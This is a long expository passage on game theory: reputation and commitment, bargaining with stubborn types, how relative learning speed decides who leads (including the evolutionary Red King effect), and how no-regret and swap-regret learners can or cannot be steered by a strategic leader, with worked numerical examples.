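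Levine and Fudenberg (1989) prove the main theorem about such reputations in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. One long-lived player meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and has seen all the earlier rounds. The opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player always takes the action it would most like to be committed to. The Stackelberg value is the most a leader can earn by committing to one fixed strategy against a follower who responds optimally, and the theorem uses the version that allows only commitments without randomness. If the long-lived player is patient enough, it earns close to this value or more in every Nash equilibrium.

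A standard example is a chain store that faces one possible competitor each year. If the competitor stays out, the store earns 2 and the competitor earns 0. If the competitor enters and the store starts a price war, both lose 1. If the store tolerates the competitor instead, it earns 0 and the competitor earns 1. A competitor will therefore enter only if it thinks the chance of a price war is at most one half.

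Suppose competitors initially think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the store always fights. Each time the store fights a competitor who thought a price war at most 50 percent likely, Bayes' rule at least doubles later competitors' estimate of the chance that it always fights. This estimate can double only nine times before exceeding 1, so a store that always fights faces at most nine price wars. With a discount factor of 0.99, always fighting is worth an average of at least 1.74 a year, and a rational store can't earn less in equilibrium because it could adopt that policy itself. With a discount factor of 0.90, the guarantee is only 0.16, since the price wars may all come first.

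Patience is therefore an advantage under the theorem, but the opponents' short horizons are just as important. They respond to what they expect this year and have no reason to hold out for better treatment later. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) explains that a long-lived opponent may suspect that the other player will stay firm only until the opponent gives in, and will then treat it worse. In that case, no record of firmness will persuade it to give in. With two equally patient players, reputation can fail even when they want the same thing. Wolitzky describes a game in which both get 1 if both choose one particular action and nothing otherwise, and each might be committed to that action. In some equilibria, both still earn almost nothing.

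Greater capability may also make a party more patient. In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) consider two players whose payoffs both halve with every second they spend computing. One player's computer performs a million operations per second, and the other's performs a million times as many. The player with the faster computer loses only a millionth as much per operation, so it can behave like a much more patient player when decisions require long calculations.

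### When both sides may be stubborn

The ability to commit may help neither party if both have it. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, each sending a binding final demand. If the letters cross in the post and the demands are incompatible, there is no deal. Fear of this outcome can discourage both from committing.

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) analyse a version with the kind of stubborn types that Abreu and Pearce later used. Here a stubborn party insists on a fixed share forever, and a rational party that imitates one may give in at any moment. After the opening demands, each waits for the other to concede.

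Suppose each party demands 60 out of 100, and each is stubborn with a probability of 1 percent. The stronger party discounts the future at 1 percent a week and the weaker at 10 percent. In equilibrium, each party concedes at a rate that makes the other just willing to wait:

rate at which party i concedes = r_j × (1 − a_i) / (a_i + a_j − 1)

Here r_j is the other party's discount rate, and a_i and a_j are the two demands as fractions of the total. The patient stronger party will wait even if the weaker concedes at a rate of only 2 percent a week, while the impatient weaker party will wait only if the stronger concedes at a rate of 20 percent a week.

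Each week of refusal reveals more about the stronger party than about the weaker one. If a party's weekly concession rate is 20 percent, about 23 weeks of refusal would prove it stubborn, but at 2 percent this would take about 230 weeks. A rational party stops waiting once it knows that the other is stubborn, so in equilibrium both must be proven stubborn at the same time. For that to happen, the weaker party must concede at the very start with a probability of about 98 percent. A rational stronger party expects to get nearly 60, and a rational weaker party 40.

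If the parties can choose from a wide range of demands, and their chances of being stubborn both become very small at the same rate, the stronger party's share approaches 91 percent in this example, the same share it would get in Rubinstein's model with very frequent offers.

Beliefs about stubbornness can outweigh patience, however. If the weaker party were more than 63 percent likely to be stubborn, and everything else stayed the same, the stronger party rather than the weaker one would sometimes concede at the start. Many agents with visibly limited reasoning could pass that threshold, since a simple program that has never changed its price is more believable than a skilled negotiator who claims to be unable to change an offer.

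The weaker party does even better if nobody thinks the stronger one might be stubborn. Abreu and Gul credit Roger Myerson with showing that if only one party might be stubborn, and offers come in quick succession, that party gets its stubborn demand almost immediately. This holds however small the chance that it is stubborn, and whatever the parties' relative patience. A stronger party known to reconsider every decision on its merits could be vulnerable to this.

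When both parties are equally patient and equally likely to be stubborn, delay wastes much of the gain. If both demand 60 of the 100, a rational party expects only 40, so delay destroys at least 20. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in the laboratory and found that people did imitate the stubborn types the experimenters had introduced.

### Faking, undoing and seeing through a commitment

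A stronger party can fake weakness as well as stubbornness. Seeman describes two students who share the credit for a ten-question assignment. One finds the last three questions too hard to be worth the effort. The other would rather do all ten alone than settle for seven, so the first student does nothing and gets full credit. A more able student could get the same result by pretending to find the questions hard. Weakness is therefore a less reliable source of bargaining power when others can't verify it.

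Schelling observed that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is. A party that can always rethink its position needs an outside constraint, such as a law or a public promise, before anyone will believe that it can't concede.

The stronger party may also try to undo the weaker party's commitment. Schelling suggests arguing that the commitment doesn't apply, or making its terms so vague that nobody can tell whether a concession would violate it. A promise to accept only "proportionate" contributions is easier to reinterpret than a promise to accept only a fixed sum. The weaker party can also make itself unreachable once it has announced its terms. A weaker party that can't be reached, or can't understand threats, may deter the stronger party from committing itself to one. If the stronger party commits itself anyway, both may suffer.

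The stronger party's ability to detect a bluff removes the weaker party's advantage only if the weaker party is bluffing. In Abreu and Gul's model, as the chance that the weaker party is truly stubborn falls to zero, the stronger party's payoff approaches the largest share that any of its own stubborn types would demand. But if the stronger party can verify that the weaker one cannot concede, it has no reason to wait, and in the game with claims of 80 and 20 it would claim 20 immediately.

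Commitments that depend on secrecy are more fragile. In one game in *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015), a player seals a choice in an envelope before an opponent with opposite interests chooses. Players with limited computing power can replace the envelope with an encrypted message that fixes the choice without revealing it. But the message corresponds to only one possible choice, so an opponent with unlimited computing power can work out the choice and respond to it. A paper envelope out of the opponent's reach would still work, because its secrecy doesn't depend on computing power.

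## How the speed of adaptation decides who leads

Being slow to change can commit a party to a course of action, just as a bet or a sealed envelope can. Suppose the stronger party's advantage is speed, so that it revises its behaviour every day while the weaker party does so once a year. By the time the weaker party reviews the results of its last change, the stronger party has long since settled on a best response to it, so the weaker party is in effect the leader and the stronger party the follower.

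A market with two firms shows what this can be worth. Both sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, at a price of 12 − q1 − q2, where q1 and q2 are the amounts they produce. Firm 1's profit is q1(12 − q1 − q2), so its best response to q2 is to produce 6 − q2/2. Similarly, firm 2's best response to q1 is 6 − q1/2. In the only Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

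If firm 1 leads, it can count on firm 2 to produce 6 − q1/2. Firm 1's profit is then q1(6 − q1/2), which is highest when it produces 6. Firm 2 responds by producing 3, and the price falls to 3. The leader earns 18 and the follower 9.

### Why slowness alone is not enough

Whether a slow firm actually earns 18 depends on how it learns. Many learning algorithms follow a gradient, which here is the change in a firm's profit for a small increase in its output. If each firm calculates its gradient as though the other's output were fixed, they adjust like this:

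new q1 = q1 + γ1(12 − 2q1 − q2)

new q2 = q2 + γ2(12 − q1 − 2q2)

The step sizes γ1 and γ2 determine how fast each firm learns. The firms stop adjusting only when both brackets are zero, which happens when each produces 4. Changing the step sizes doesn't change where the brackets are zero, so a firm that learns a thousand times more slowly than its rival still ends up earning 16. Even if it starts at 6 with its rival at 3, it cuts its output, because its bracket is 12 − 12 − 3 = −3. In the earlier model of two agents on a line, the ratio of the rates determined where they met because they could come to rest at any point they shared, rather than at only one.

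To lead, the slow firm must also take its rival's response into account. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, add this response to the leader's gradient. If u1 and u2 are the payoffs of the leader and the follower, and x1 and x2 are their actions, the updates are

new x1 = x1 + γ1[∂u1/∂x1 + (∂u1/∂x2) × r′(x1)]

new x2 = x2 + γ2 × ∂u2/∂x2

Here r′(x1) is the change in the follower's best response when the leader's action rises by one unit. It equals −(∂²u2/∂x1∂x2) / (∂²u2/∂x2²), which is −1/2 in the duopoly. The follower therefore cuts half a unit for each extra unit the leader produces, which limits the fall in price. The leader's bracket becomes 12 − 1.5q1 − q2. Both brackets are now zero when the leader produces 6 and the follower 3.

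The calculation assumes that the follower has already finished responding, so the follower must learn much faster than the leader. The leader's step size γ1 and the follower's step size γ2 must satisfy γ1 = o(γ2), meaning that the ratio γ1/γ2 shrinks towards zero as learning goes on. Both step sizes must also shrink, but slowly enough that their sums are infinite, which lets the parties cover any distance. The sums of their squares must be finite. Fiez and colleagues used 1/k for the leader at step k and 1/k^(2/3) for the follower, which makes the leader's step size a tenth of the follower's after 1,000 steps and a hundredth after a million.

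In a simulation of a larger and noisier duopoly, where the leader had slightly higher costs, the leader earned about 1,048, compared with 944 when both firms used plain gradients. The follower's profit fell from 1,115 to 660. Under certain stability conditions, learning in zero-sum games ends at the leader's preferred outcome, but in other games the parties may settle somewhere else.

The leader's formula also requires knowledge of the follower's payoffs, which a weaker party may not have. But a slow party can find the same answer by trial and error. Suppose the slow firm tries a different output each year and its rival always settles on a best response within a few days. These are the slow firm's profits per period once the rival has settled:

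| Slow firm's output | Rival's output | Price | Slow firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 |

A firm that compares its annual accounts will end up with an output of 6 without knowing anything about its rival's costs or plans, as long as it judges each output by the results after the rival has responded. Experimenters have looked for this kind of effect by varying how fast a machine adapts to people. A leader that knows the follower's learning rule can sometimes do better still by changing its own action as the follower learns.

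### When following pays better

Fiez and colleagues restate a known result that a leader does at least as well as it would in its best Nash equilibrium if the follower's best response is always unique. But the follower may do better than the leader.

Suppose the two firms set prices instead of quantities, and their products are similar but not identical. Each sells 12 − 2 × (its own price) + (the other's price), again at no cost. In the Nash equilibrium both charge 4 and earn 32. If firm 1 sets its price first, it charges about 4.29, because it knows that a higher price will lead firm 2 to raise its own. Firm 2 then undercuts it slightly, charging about 4.07. Firm 1 earns 32.1 and firm 2 earns 33.2. Both earn more than in the Nash equilibrium, but each would rather be the follower because the follower gains more.

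In a zero-sum game such as matching pennies, a player that adapts slowly can lose badly because the other player can predict its choices. It can still protect itself by tossing the coin, but only if it can keep each result secret until the other player has chosen.

### Choosing how fast to adapt

A fast party can usually slow down if it prefers to lead, but a slow party often can't speed up. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) examines this choice when an organisation uses a predictive model to judge people, who then change their behaviour to get a better result. Loan applicants, for example, may sign up for extra credit cards to improve their credit scores. Earlier research assumed that the organisation led by publishing a model and that people responded immediately. In this paper, both sides learn over time. A proactive organisation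 updates its model less often than people adapt, and a reactive one updates it more often.

Suppose an email provider retrains its spam filter every couple of hours, while spammers revise their emails once a week. A spammer's success that week depends on how the filter treats the new emails after retraining, and hardly at all on the old filter, so the spammers lead. If the provider kept the same filter for months, the spammers would tailor their emails to it, and the provider would lead. Zrnic and colleagues prove that if the gap in update frequency is large enough and the payoffs meet some conditions, fairly simple learning rules bring the two sides to the equilibrium in which the slower side leads. As in the duopoly, the slower side must learn from results that include the other side's reaction.

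Ride-sharing drivers have used a platform's speed in this way. Groups of drivers log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then log back on. The platform has far more data and computing power than the drivers, but they can lead because it reacts so quickly. They have to act together, since one driver logging off barely affects the fare. This difficulty doesn't arise in the model, where everyone who faces the algorithm is a single player.

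An organisation might be expected to prefer leading, but Zrnic and colleagues found cases in which both sides are better off when the people lead. In one, the organisation uses linear regression to predict an outcome from people's features, and people want the prediction to be as high as possible. They can shift their features by up to a distance B at no cost. If the true relationship between features and outcome has strength 1, and B is 2, their formulas give these results:

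| | Organisation leads | People lead |
|---|---|---|
| How far people shift their features | 2 | 1 |
| Weight on the features, as a fraction of the true weight | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| People's average gain in predicted outcome | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Organisation's loss beyond unavoidable error | 0.4 | 0.25 |

When the organisation leads, the weights are already fixed when people respond, so they shift their features as far as they can. The organisation anticipates this and gives the features little weight. When people lead, a larger shift makes the organisation reduce the weight. A shift of size B gains them B/(1 + B²), which is highest when B is 1, so they stop there even if they could go further. The organisation then gets less distorted data than when it leads, and people benefit more. If people can't shift their features by more than 1, it makes no difference who leads.

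In a second case, where logistic regression sorts people into two classes, neither side does worse when the people lead, and sometimes both do better. These results cover only two learning problems, and in general either side may prefer to lead or to follow.

In the quantity-setting duopoly, for example, the faster firm would rather lead, and it could fix its output at 6 and wait for the slow firm's next annual review. But if the slow firm also keeps producing 6, the price falls to zero and neither firm earns anything, so the result depends on which can hold out longer. A weaker party's slowness is therefore a secure advantage only if the stronger party also prefers to follow, or would lose too much by not adapting.

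### The Red King effect

When a game has several equilibria, how fast each party adapts relative to the other can determine which one they reach, even if neither looks ahead. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, argued that in mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species, the slower-evolving one is likely to gain the larger share. Biologists studying how species evolve together had long thought of speed as an advantage. They named the race between hosts and parasites after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place.

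Ants, for instance, protect some caterpillars in exchange for food. Each species would do best by providing little and receiving a lot. Suppose every individual is either generous or selfish, and earns the following from meeting a member of the other species:

| | Partner is generous | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Generous individual | 1.5 | 1 |
| Selfish individual | 2 | 0 |

Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, explain the effect with a game in which a generous individual earns 1 + 0.5y on average and a selfish one earns 2y, where y is the fraction of the other species that is generous. A selfish individual therefore earns more when y is above two thirds, and a generous one earns more when y is below it.

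A type of behaviour that earns more than the average for its species becomes more common. If x and y are the generous fractions of species 1 and species 2, and r1 and r2 are the speeds at which the two species evolve, they change at these rates:

rate of change of x = r1 × x(1 − x)(1 − 1.5y)

rate of change of y = r2 × y(1 − y)(1 − 1.5x)

Evolution almost always ends with one species entirely generous and the other entirely selfish. The starting point determines which species becomes selfish, and the set of starting points that lead to an outcome is called its basin of attraction. When both species evolve at the same speed, the boundary between the two basins is the line x = y, where both start equally selfish, so the species that starts out more selfish ends up selfish.

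If more than two thirds of each species starts out generous, selfish individuals do better in both. The faster species becomes selfish first, and the slower one has to remain generous. If less than two thirds of each species starts out generous, generous individuals do better in both, so the faster species becomes generous first and the slower one can then be selfish. If only one species starts out above two thirds, it ends up generous however fast each adapts.

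Suppose half of species 1 and 40 percent of species 2 are generous at first. If both evolve at the same speed, species 1 ends up generous. If species 1 evolves at one eighth of the speed of species 2, the boundary between the two outcomes moves, and from the same starting point species 1 ends up selfish and species 2 generous. Generosity spreads to more than two thirds of species 2 while species 1 has changed very little, and from then on selfishness does better than generosity in species 1.

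If species 1 evolves extremely slowly, it ends up selfish whenever it starts out less than two thirds generous. If all starting points are equally likely, this happens two thirds of the time, compared with half the time when both species evolve at the same speed.

Bergstrom and Lachmann compare slow evolution to tying a negotiator's hands, since it commits a species to its threats without any planning. The Max Planck Society's *Evolving slower gets you the bigger piece of the pie* (2003) describes a possible further advantage for the slow species. Each species multiplies fastest in places where it is selfish and its partner is generous, so migrants tend to be selfish. When migrants of both species meet, both are often selfish, and this starting point favours the slower species.

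### When the faster population wins

The Red King effect depends on how often the two populations start out where both need to concede. Gokhale and Traulsen also studied a version in which each individual interacts with 19 members of the other species at once. One generous participant is enough to produce the benefit, and the generous participants share the burden of producing it. Selfishness is the better strategy once about 6.3 percent of the other species is generous. From most starting points, both species do better by becoming selfish, and the faster one does so first. A species that evolves extremely slowly would become selfish only if it started out less than 6.3 percent generous. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, found that rewards for cooperation and unequal payoffs can also shift the advantage from one species to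 the other.

With two players, whether the slower or the faster population has the advantage depends on the payoff when both give way. *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* (Veller, Hayward and colleagues, 2017) describes a game in which, if only one side gives way, that side gets 1 and the other gets 2. Both get 0 if neither gives way and k if both do. Bergstrom and Lachmann found that the slower population has the larger basin of attraction when k is above 1, and the faster one does when k is below 1. In the ant and caterpillar example, k is 1.5. When k is exactly 1, the two basins are equal whatever the speeds. *Individual strategies in complementarity games and population dynamics* (Jost and Li, 2018) shows this for a similar bargaining game.

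In the earlier example of two firms choosing file formats, k is 0 because two firms that each adopt the other's format are still incompatible. Across all possible starting mixtures, a faster population of firms would have the advantage. But two firms that start by insisting on their own formats are already at the point where one has to concede, so the slower one still gets its way.

Veller and colleagues also found that short-run results may not last. Rare mutations eventually move the populations back and forth between the two equilibria, so the starting point stops mattering. In their model, a species then does no better or worse for having shorter generations or more mutations than the other. The strength of selection still matters. When k is small, stronger selection helps a population in the short run but hurts it in the long run, and the reverse is true when k is large. In games where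 one side's gain is the other's loss, every kind of faster evolution they studied is an advantage in the long run.

Simpler behaviour can also win better terms for a whole population, though not necessarily because it is slow. Jost and Li simulated populations of buyers and sellers who made a deal whenever the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's demand. A population whose members remembered only their last opponent's bid got better terms than one whose members remembered the last two. One explanation, which resembles the Red King effect, is that traders with more information adjusted more readily to odd bids from the other side. Another is that speed is an advantage, because a simple strategy takes less time to learn and the simpler population may therefore settle into a favourable position first. An individual could still gain by being cleverer than the rest of its own population,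 even if the population did worse when all its members were clever.

### Minorities and senior scientists

People also learn at different speeds because of their circumstances. Bruner's *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* describes a cultural Red King effect, in which a minority can end up with less just because it is smaller, even without prejudice or any difference between the groups' members. If a minority makes up 10 percent of a population and people meet at random, about 90 percent of a minority member's encounters are with the majority, while only 10 percent of a majority member's are with the minority. Each minority member therefore gets nine times as much practice with the other group and learns how to deal with it much sooner.

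Suppose two people divide 10 units. Each can demand 4, 5 or 6, and both get nothing if their demands total more than 10. If the other person is equally likely to make each demand, asking for 4 always earns 4, while asking for 5 earns 3.3 on average and asking for 6 earns 2. A minority that learns faster than the majority therefore tends to adopt the low demand first, and the majority then learns that it can demand 6 from the minority. If the possible demands are 2, 5 and 8, however, asking for 2 earns less on average than asking for 5 or 8, so fast learning needn't lead to low demands. The effect also depends on people learning gradually from their payoffs, and doesn't arise if they switch straight to a best response.

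*On the emergence of minority disadvantage* (2019) tested the idea in an experiment with 112 people in 14 trials, in which members of a larger and a smaller group bargained repeatedly. The smaller groups ended up with fewer resources, and the difference was statistically significant. This fits the theory, although a fairly small laboratory experiment can't show how much of the inequality in real societies arises this way.

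A group may also adapt faster because it has more to lose. In *The Evolution of Scientific Credit*, Handfield and Zollman (2025) model how a junior and a senior scientist settle on a rule for ordering their names on a paper. One rule lists the larger contributor first, and the other always lists the junior scientist first. They fail to work together only if the senior scientist insists on ordering by contribution while the junior insists on always being listed first. Being listed first is valuable in the model because readers sometimes give the first author all the credit.

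If the senior scientist is likely to contribute more, the senior loses more when a collaboration fails. Senior scientists in the model therefore adapt faster, and they move towards accepting the rule that puts juniors first, since it is compatible with whatever the junior proposes. Junior scientists have less to lose, so they adapt more slowly and often end up with the rule they prefer. Handfield and Zollman suggest that this may help explain why the senior author comes last in many laboratory sciences.

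The result would reverse if junior scientists were under more pressure to adapt. Junior scientists have less secure jobs, but senior scientists often manage more collaborations and need a steady flow of papers to renew their grants and keep their laboratories running. Handfield and Zollman leave open which pressure is greater in a given field. Their explanation also works less well for alphabetical order, which could emerge this way only if scientists with names late in the alphabet consistently had more to lose.

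## How a learner can be steered, and learning rules that prevent it

A leader that commits to one strategy and lets the follower settle on a best response can earn at most its Stackelberg value. The leader can sometimes earn more by changing its strategy while the follower is still learning. The stronger party, acting as leader, then has the advantage of planning over the whole series of rounds, while the weaker party moves towards whatever has worked best so far. The weaker party can be a good learner by the usual standard and still be easy to exploit.

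### The usual standard for a good learner

Suppose a learner chooses one of several actions in each of n rounds and then finds out what every action would have earned. Let u_i(a) be the payoff of action a in round i, and a_i the action it chose. Its regret is the average amount by which the best single action would have beaten it:

regret = (1/n) × [max over a of Σ u_i(a) − Σ u_i(a_i)]

A learner is no-regret if its regret shrinks to zero as the rounds go on, whatever the other party does. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews several simple rules that achieve this. One of them, exponential weights, raises an action's weight by a fixed percentage for each unit of payoff the action would have earned, and picks actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. With three actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, its expected regret is at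 most 0.021 per round. The randomness is essential because an opponent that could predict the learner's choices could make each of them a bad one.

Exponential weights and many other standard rules are mean-based, which means that if an action's average payoff so far is more than a small margin γ below that of the best action, the learner plays it with probability at most γ. A mean-based learner gives a payoff from the distant past as much weight as one from the last round.

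### How old averages mislead the learner

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, devised a game that turns this into a weakness, and Hartline's review works through it. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

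Here ε is a small positive number, say 0.1. The leader wants to play Down while the learner plays Right, but the learner's best response to Down is Mid. If the leader commits to playing Up with probability p, Mid earns the learner 1 − 2p on average and Right earns it 0. When p is below one half, the learner plays Mid and the leader gets −2. When p is between one half and about 0.91, the learner plays Right and the leader gets 2 − 4p, which is at most 0. Above that, the learner plays Left and the leader gets 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

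Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the leader plays Up for the first 500 and Down for the rest. These are the total payoffs that each of the learner's actions would have earned so far:

| After round | Left | Mid | Right | What the learner plays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | (end) |

While the leader plays Up, Left is the best action and builds a lead of 50. After the leader switches to Down, Left loses 1 per round, so its lead lasts another 50 rounds. The learner then switches to Right, and the leader earns 2 in each of the remaining 450 rounds, for a total of 900, or an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game. With a smaller ε, the learner abandons Left sooner, and the leader earns close to 2 per round throughout the second half.

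Mid would have been the best action in every one of the last 500 rounds. But its total starts the second half 500 behind Right's because of what Mid would have lost against Up, and it catches up only at the end. The table describes a learner that always plays the action with the highest total. A real mean-based learner shifts more gradually, which reduces the leader's payoff per round by an amount that becomes negligible in a long game. The leader doesn't need to know which mean-based rule the learner uses, since the same plan works against all of them.

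The learner gained 50 in the first half, lost 50 before leaving Left, and then earned nothing, so its total is 0. No single action would have earned more over the whole game, so its regret, the usual measure of a learner's performance, is zero. But it would have earned 550 by playing Left in the first half and Mid in the second.

The learner in this game gets 0, the same as at the Stackelberg outcome. In other games the leader's extra gain comes directly from the learner. Hartline recounts a result by Mark Braverman and colleagues (2018) about a seller who deals repeatedly with a mean-based buyer whose value for the goods varies. The seller can extract almost the entire value of the trade. In the earlier example, where values were spread evenly between 0 and 100, this would raise the seller's average income from 25 to nearly 50 and reduce the buyer's average gain from 12.5 to almost nothing.

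Deng and colleagues prove that no leader can beat its Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total, or if the learner has only two actions. The leader in the game above therefore could not beat that value without the learner's third action.

### Swap regret

A stricter standard compares the learner with more alternatives. Let f be a rule for replacing actions, such as "play Mid whenever you played Right, and change nothing else". Swap regret is the average gain the learner missed by not following the best such rule:

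swap regret = (1/n) × max over f of Σ [u_i(f(a_i)) − u_i(a_i)]

In the example, the learner played Right in 450 rounds and earned nothing from them. Playing Mid in those rounds would have earned it 450, so its swap regret is 0.45 per round, even though its ordinary regret is zero.

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any ordinary no-regret rule into one that also keeps swap regret low. The learner runs a separate copy of the rule for each action. The copy for Right weights each round by the probability that the learner plays Right in that round. Each copy recommends probabilities for the next move, and the learner combines them so that the chance of consulting the copy for an action equals the chance of playing that action. With three actions and 10,000 rounds, an improved version of the method guarantees swap regret of at most about 0.036 per round, compared with a bound of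 0.021 for ordinary regret.

Such a learner escapes the trap because its copy for Right has recorded almost no rounds when the learner leaves Left and starts to play Right. The new rounds all favour Mid by 1 each, so the learner soon moves on to Mid. If the leader kept to its plan, it would lose 2 in nearly every remaining round and finish with about −900.

Deng and colleagues prove that this protection holds in every two-player game in which both players' payoffs are fixed. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. Across the rounds in which the learner played some action b, the frequencies of the leader's actions form a mixed strategy. If the learner has no swap regret, replacing b with another action in those rounds wouldn't have raised its payoff, so b is a best response to that mixed strategy. The leader could therefore have had the same average payoff by committing to the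 mixed strategy, and by definition this payoff can't exceed the Stackelberg value. The same holds for each of the learner's other actions, so the leader's average payoff over the whole game can't exceed the Stackelberg value either.

A real learner always has a little swap regret. Hartline shows that if its average regret is ρ_b in the rounds where it plays b, the leader can exceed the Stackelberg value in those rounds by at most C × ρ_b, where C is a constant that depends on the game. Averaging over all rounds gives

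leader's average payoff ≤ Stackelberg value + C × swap regret

The leader can also guarantee itself nearly this value by playing its Stackelberg strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the learner strictly prefers the intended response. Any no-regret learner eventually gives that response, so the leader has no reason to use a more complicated strategy.

### What the cap leaves open

The Stackelberg value limits what the leader gets, but the learner's share may still be small. Low swap regret makes a party hard to trick, but it also makes that party adapt reliably to a leader's fixed strategy. In the earlier game where each party claims 80 or 20 out of 100, a leader that always claims 80 teaches a no-swap-regret learner to claim 20, and the learner incurs no swap regret by doing so.

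A party may therefore do better by leading than by learning. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, studied two parties that both keep their swap regret low. In almost every game without a Nash equilibrium in non-random strategies, at least one party could do significantly better by switching to its Stackelberg strategy. The paper also describes games in which a party facing a no-swap-regret learner never does better, and sometimes does worse, by keeping its own swap regret low rather than just its ordinary regret.

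Protection can also take a long time to arrive, because the constant C may be huge. Hartline gives this example, again with the leader's payoff first:

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 0 | 0, ε |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The learner prefers Right whenever the leader might play Up, so the Stackelberg value is 0. But if ε is 0.01, a learner that always played Left against Up would have a swap regret of only 0.01, and the leader would earn 1 in every round. If the learner uses a rule designed for payoffs of up to 1, its swap regret isn't guaranteed to fall below 0.01 until about 55,000 rounds have passed. Until then, playing Left loses the learner at most 0.01 per round but gains the leader a hundred times as much, and the learner might have been able to get something in return.

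The theorem assumes that the learner's payoffs stay the same. A buyer whose value for the goods changes from round to round needs a plan for every value, and a learner in such games must meet a stronger condition than low swap regret. The same is true in games where the parties take turns making several moves.

The protection does not automatically extend to a group. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, consider sellers who use pricing algorithms on a marketplace whose owner has far more data than any of them. Even if every seller's algorithm has no swap regret, the owner may earn more by varying its policy over time than by keeping any fixed policy. The sellers could prevent this by sharing secret random numbers and acting as a single learner, but they may not trust one another, and regulators often restrict what competitors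 may share.

Collina and colleagues designed algorithms that protect the sellers jointly without shared randomness. The sellers need to know one another's payoffs, but not what the owner wants. In each round, however, the algorithms have to compute a Nash equilibrium of a specially built game, which can take impractically long when the game is large. They also prove that no efficient method can replace this step in every game unless Nash equilibria can be computed efficiently in general, which computer scientists consider unlikely. A group of weaker parties may therefore need a lot of computing power to get the protection that one of them could get with little computation if it faced the owner alone.

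### What the steering party has to know

The leader in these examples knows the learner's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, ask what happens if it doesn't. They prove that no leader can be sure of earning its Stackelberg value against every no-regret learner whose payoffs it has to discover. Their proof uses a leader that faces one of two possible learners, here called rigid and flexible:

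| Leader, learner | Leader's payoff | Rigid learner's payoff | Flexible learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top, B | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Bottom, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom, B | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The rigid learner always prefers B, so the leader's best option is to play Bottom and earn 0.1. The flexible learner prefers A if the leader plays Top more than half the time. A leader that knew this would play Top just over half the time, and both would earn about 0.5.

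But a flexible learner can imitate a rigid one by playing B from the start. A leader determined to get its full 0.1 from rigid learners will then almost always play Bottom. B is a best response to Bottom, so the flexible learner has no regret. It earns 1 instead of 0.5, while the leader gets 0.1 instead of 0.5. If the leader plays Top too often, the learner can switch to an ordinary no-regret rule to keep its regret low.

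The result rules out a guarantee for the leader, but the leader can still gain on average. If it thinks the two kinds of learner are equally likely, it can play Top just over half the time, whatever the learner does. A flexible learner eventually has to give in or build up regret. The leader then averages about 0.5 against flexible learners and 0.05 against rigid ones, or 0.275 overall, well above 0.1.

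The flexible learner's bluff also depends on its regret being measured over the whole game. It can hold out through a long test if it expects the leader to go back to Bottom afterwards, because its later gains will make up for its earlier losses. A learner that keeps its regret low in every long stretch of play can't do this. Brown and colleagues show that a leader can find its Stackelberg strategy against such learners fairly quickly.

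A leader that knows the learner's rule can also use it to infer what the learner wants from what it does. Suppose the learner has two actions and always shifts towards the one that would have done better in the last round. Each shift shows which action the learner prefers against the mixture the leader has just played. If the leader also has two actions, it can search for the mixture at which the learner's preference changes, halving the remaining range each time. Ten rounds locate it to within a thousandth. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar method for another common family of rules, with any number of actions. The leader tries each of its own actions and works out the learner's payoffs from the size of the learner's adjustments. If the learner adds random noise to its behaviour, the leader can average it out by repeating the test.

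Learners are harder to figure out when their learning rules have long memories. To see how a mean-based learner responds to a new strategy, the leader must play that strategy long enough to outweigh all the earlier rounds. If every test has to last twice as long as the previous one, the twentieth takes more than 500,000 times as long as the first. Brown and colleagues found games in which the number of rounds needed to identify the Stackelberg strategy grows exponentially with the number of actions against a mean-based learner, but only polynomially against any no-swap-regret learner. No-swap-regret learners are therefore easier for a leader to figure out, even though they are harder to exploit. This may also benefit the learner in games where both parties gain when one of them leads.

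A good prediction of the learner's behaviour removes much of this difficulty. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) show that a leader with an accurate simulator of the learner needs only a polynomial number of rounds, including rounds against the simulator. A stronger party with data on many similar learners might be able to build such a simulator.

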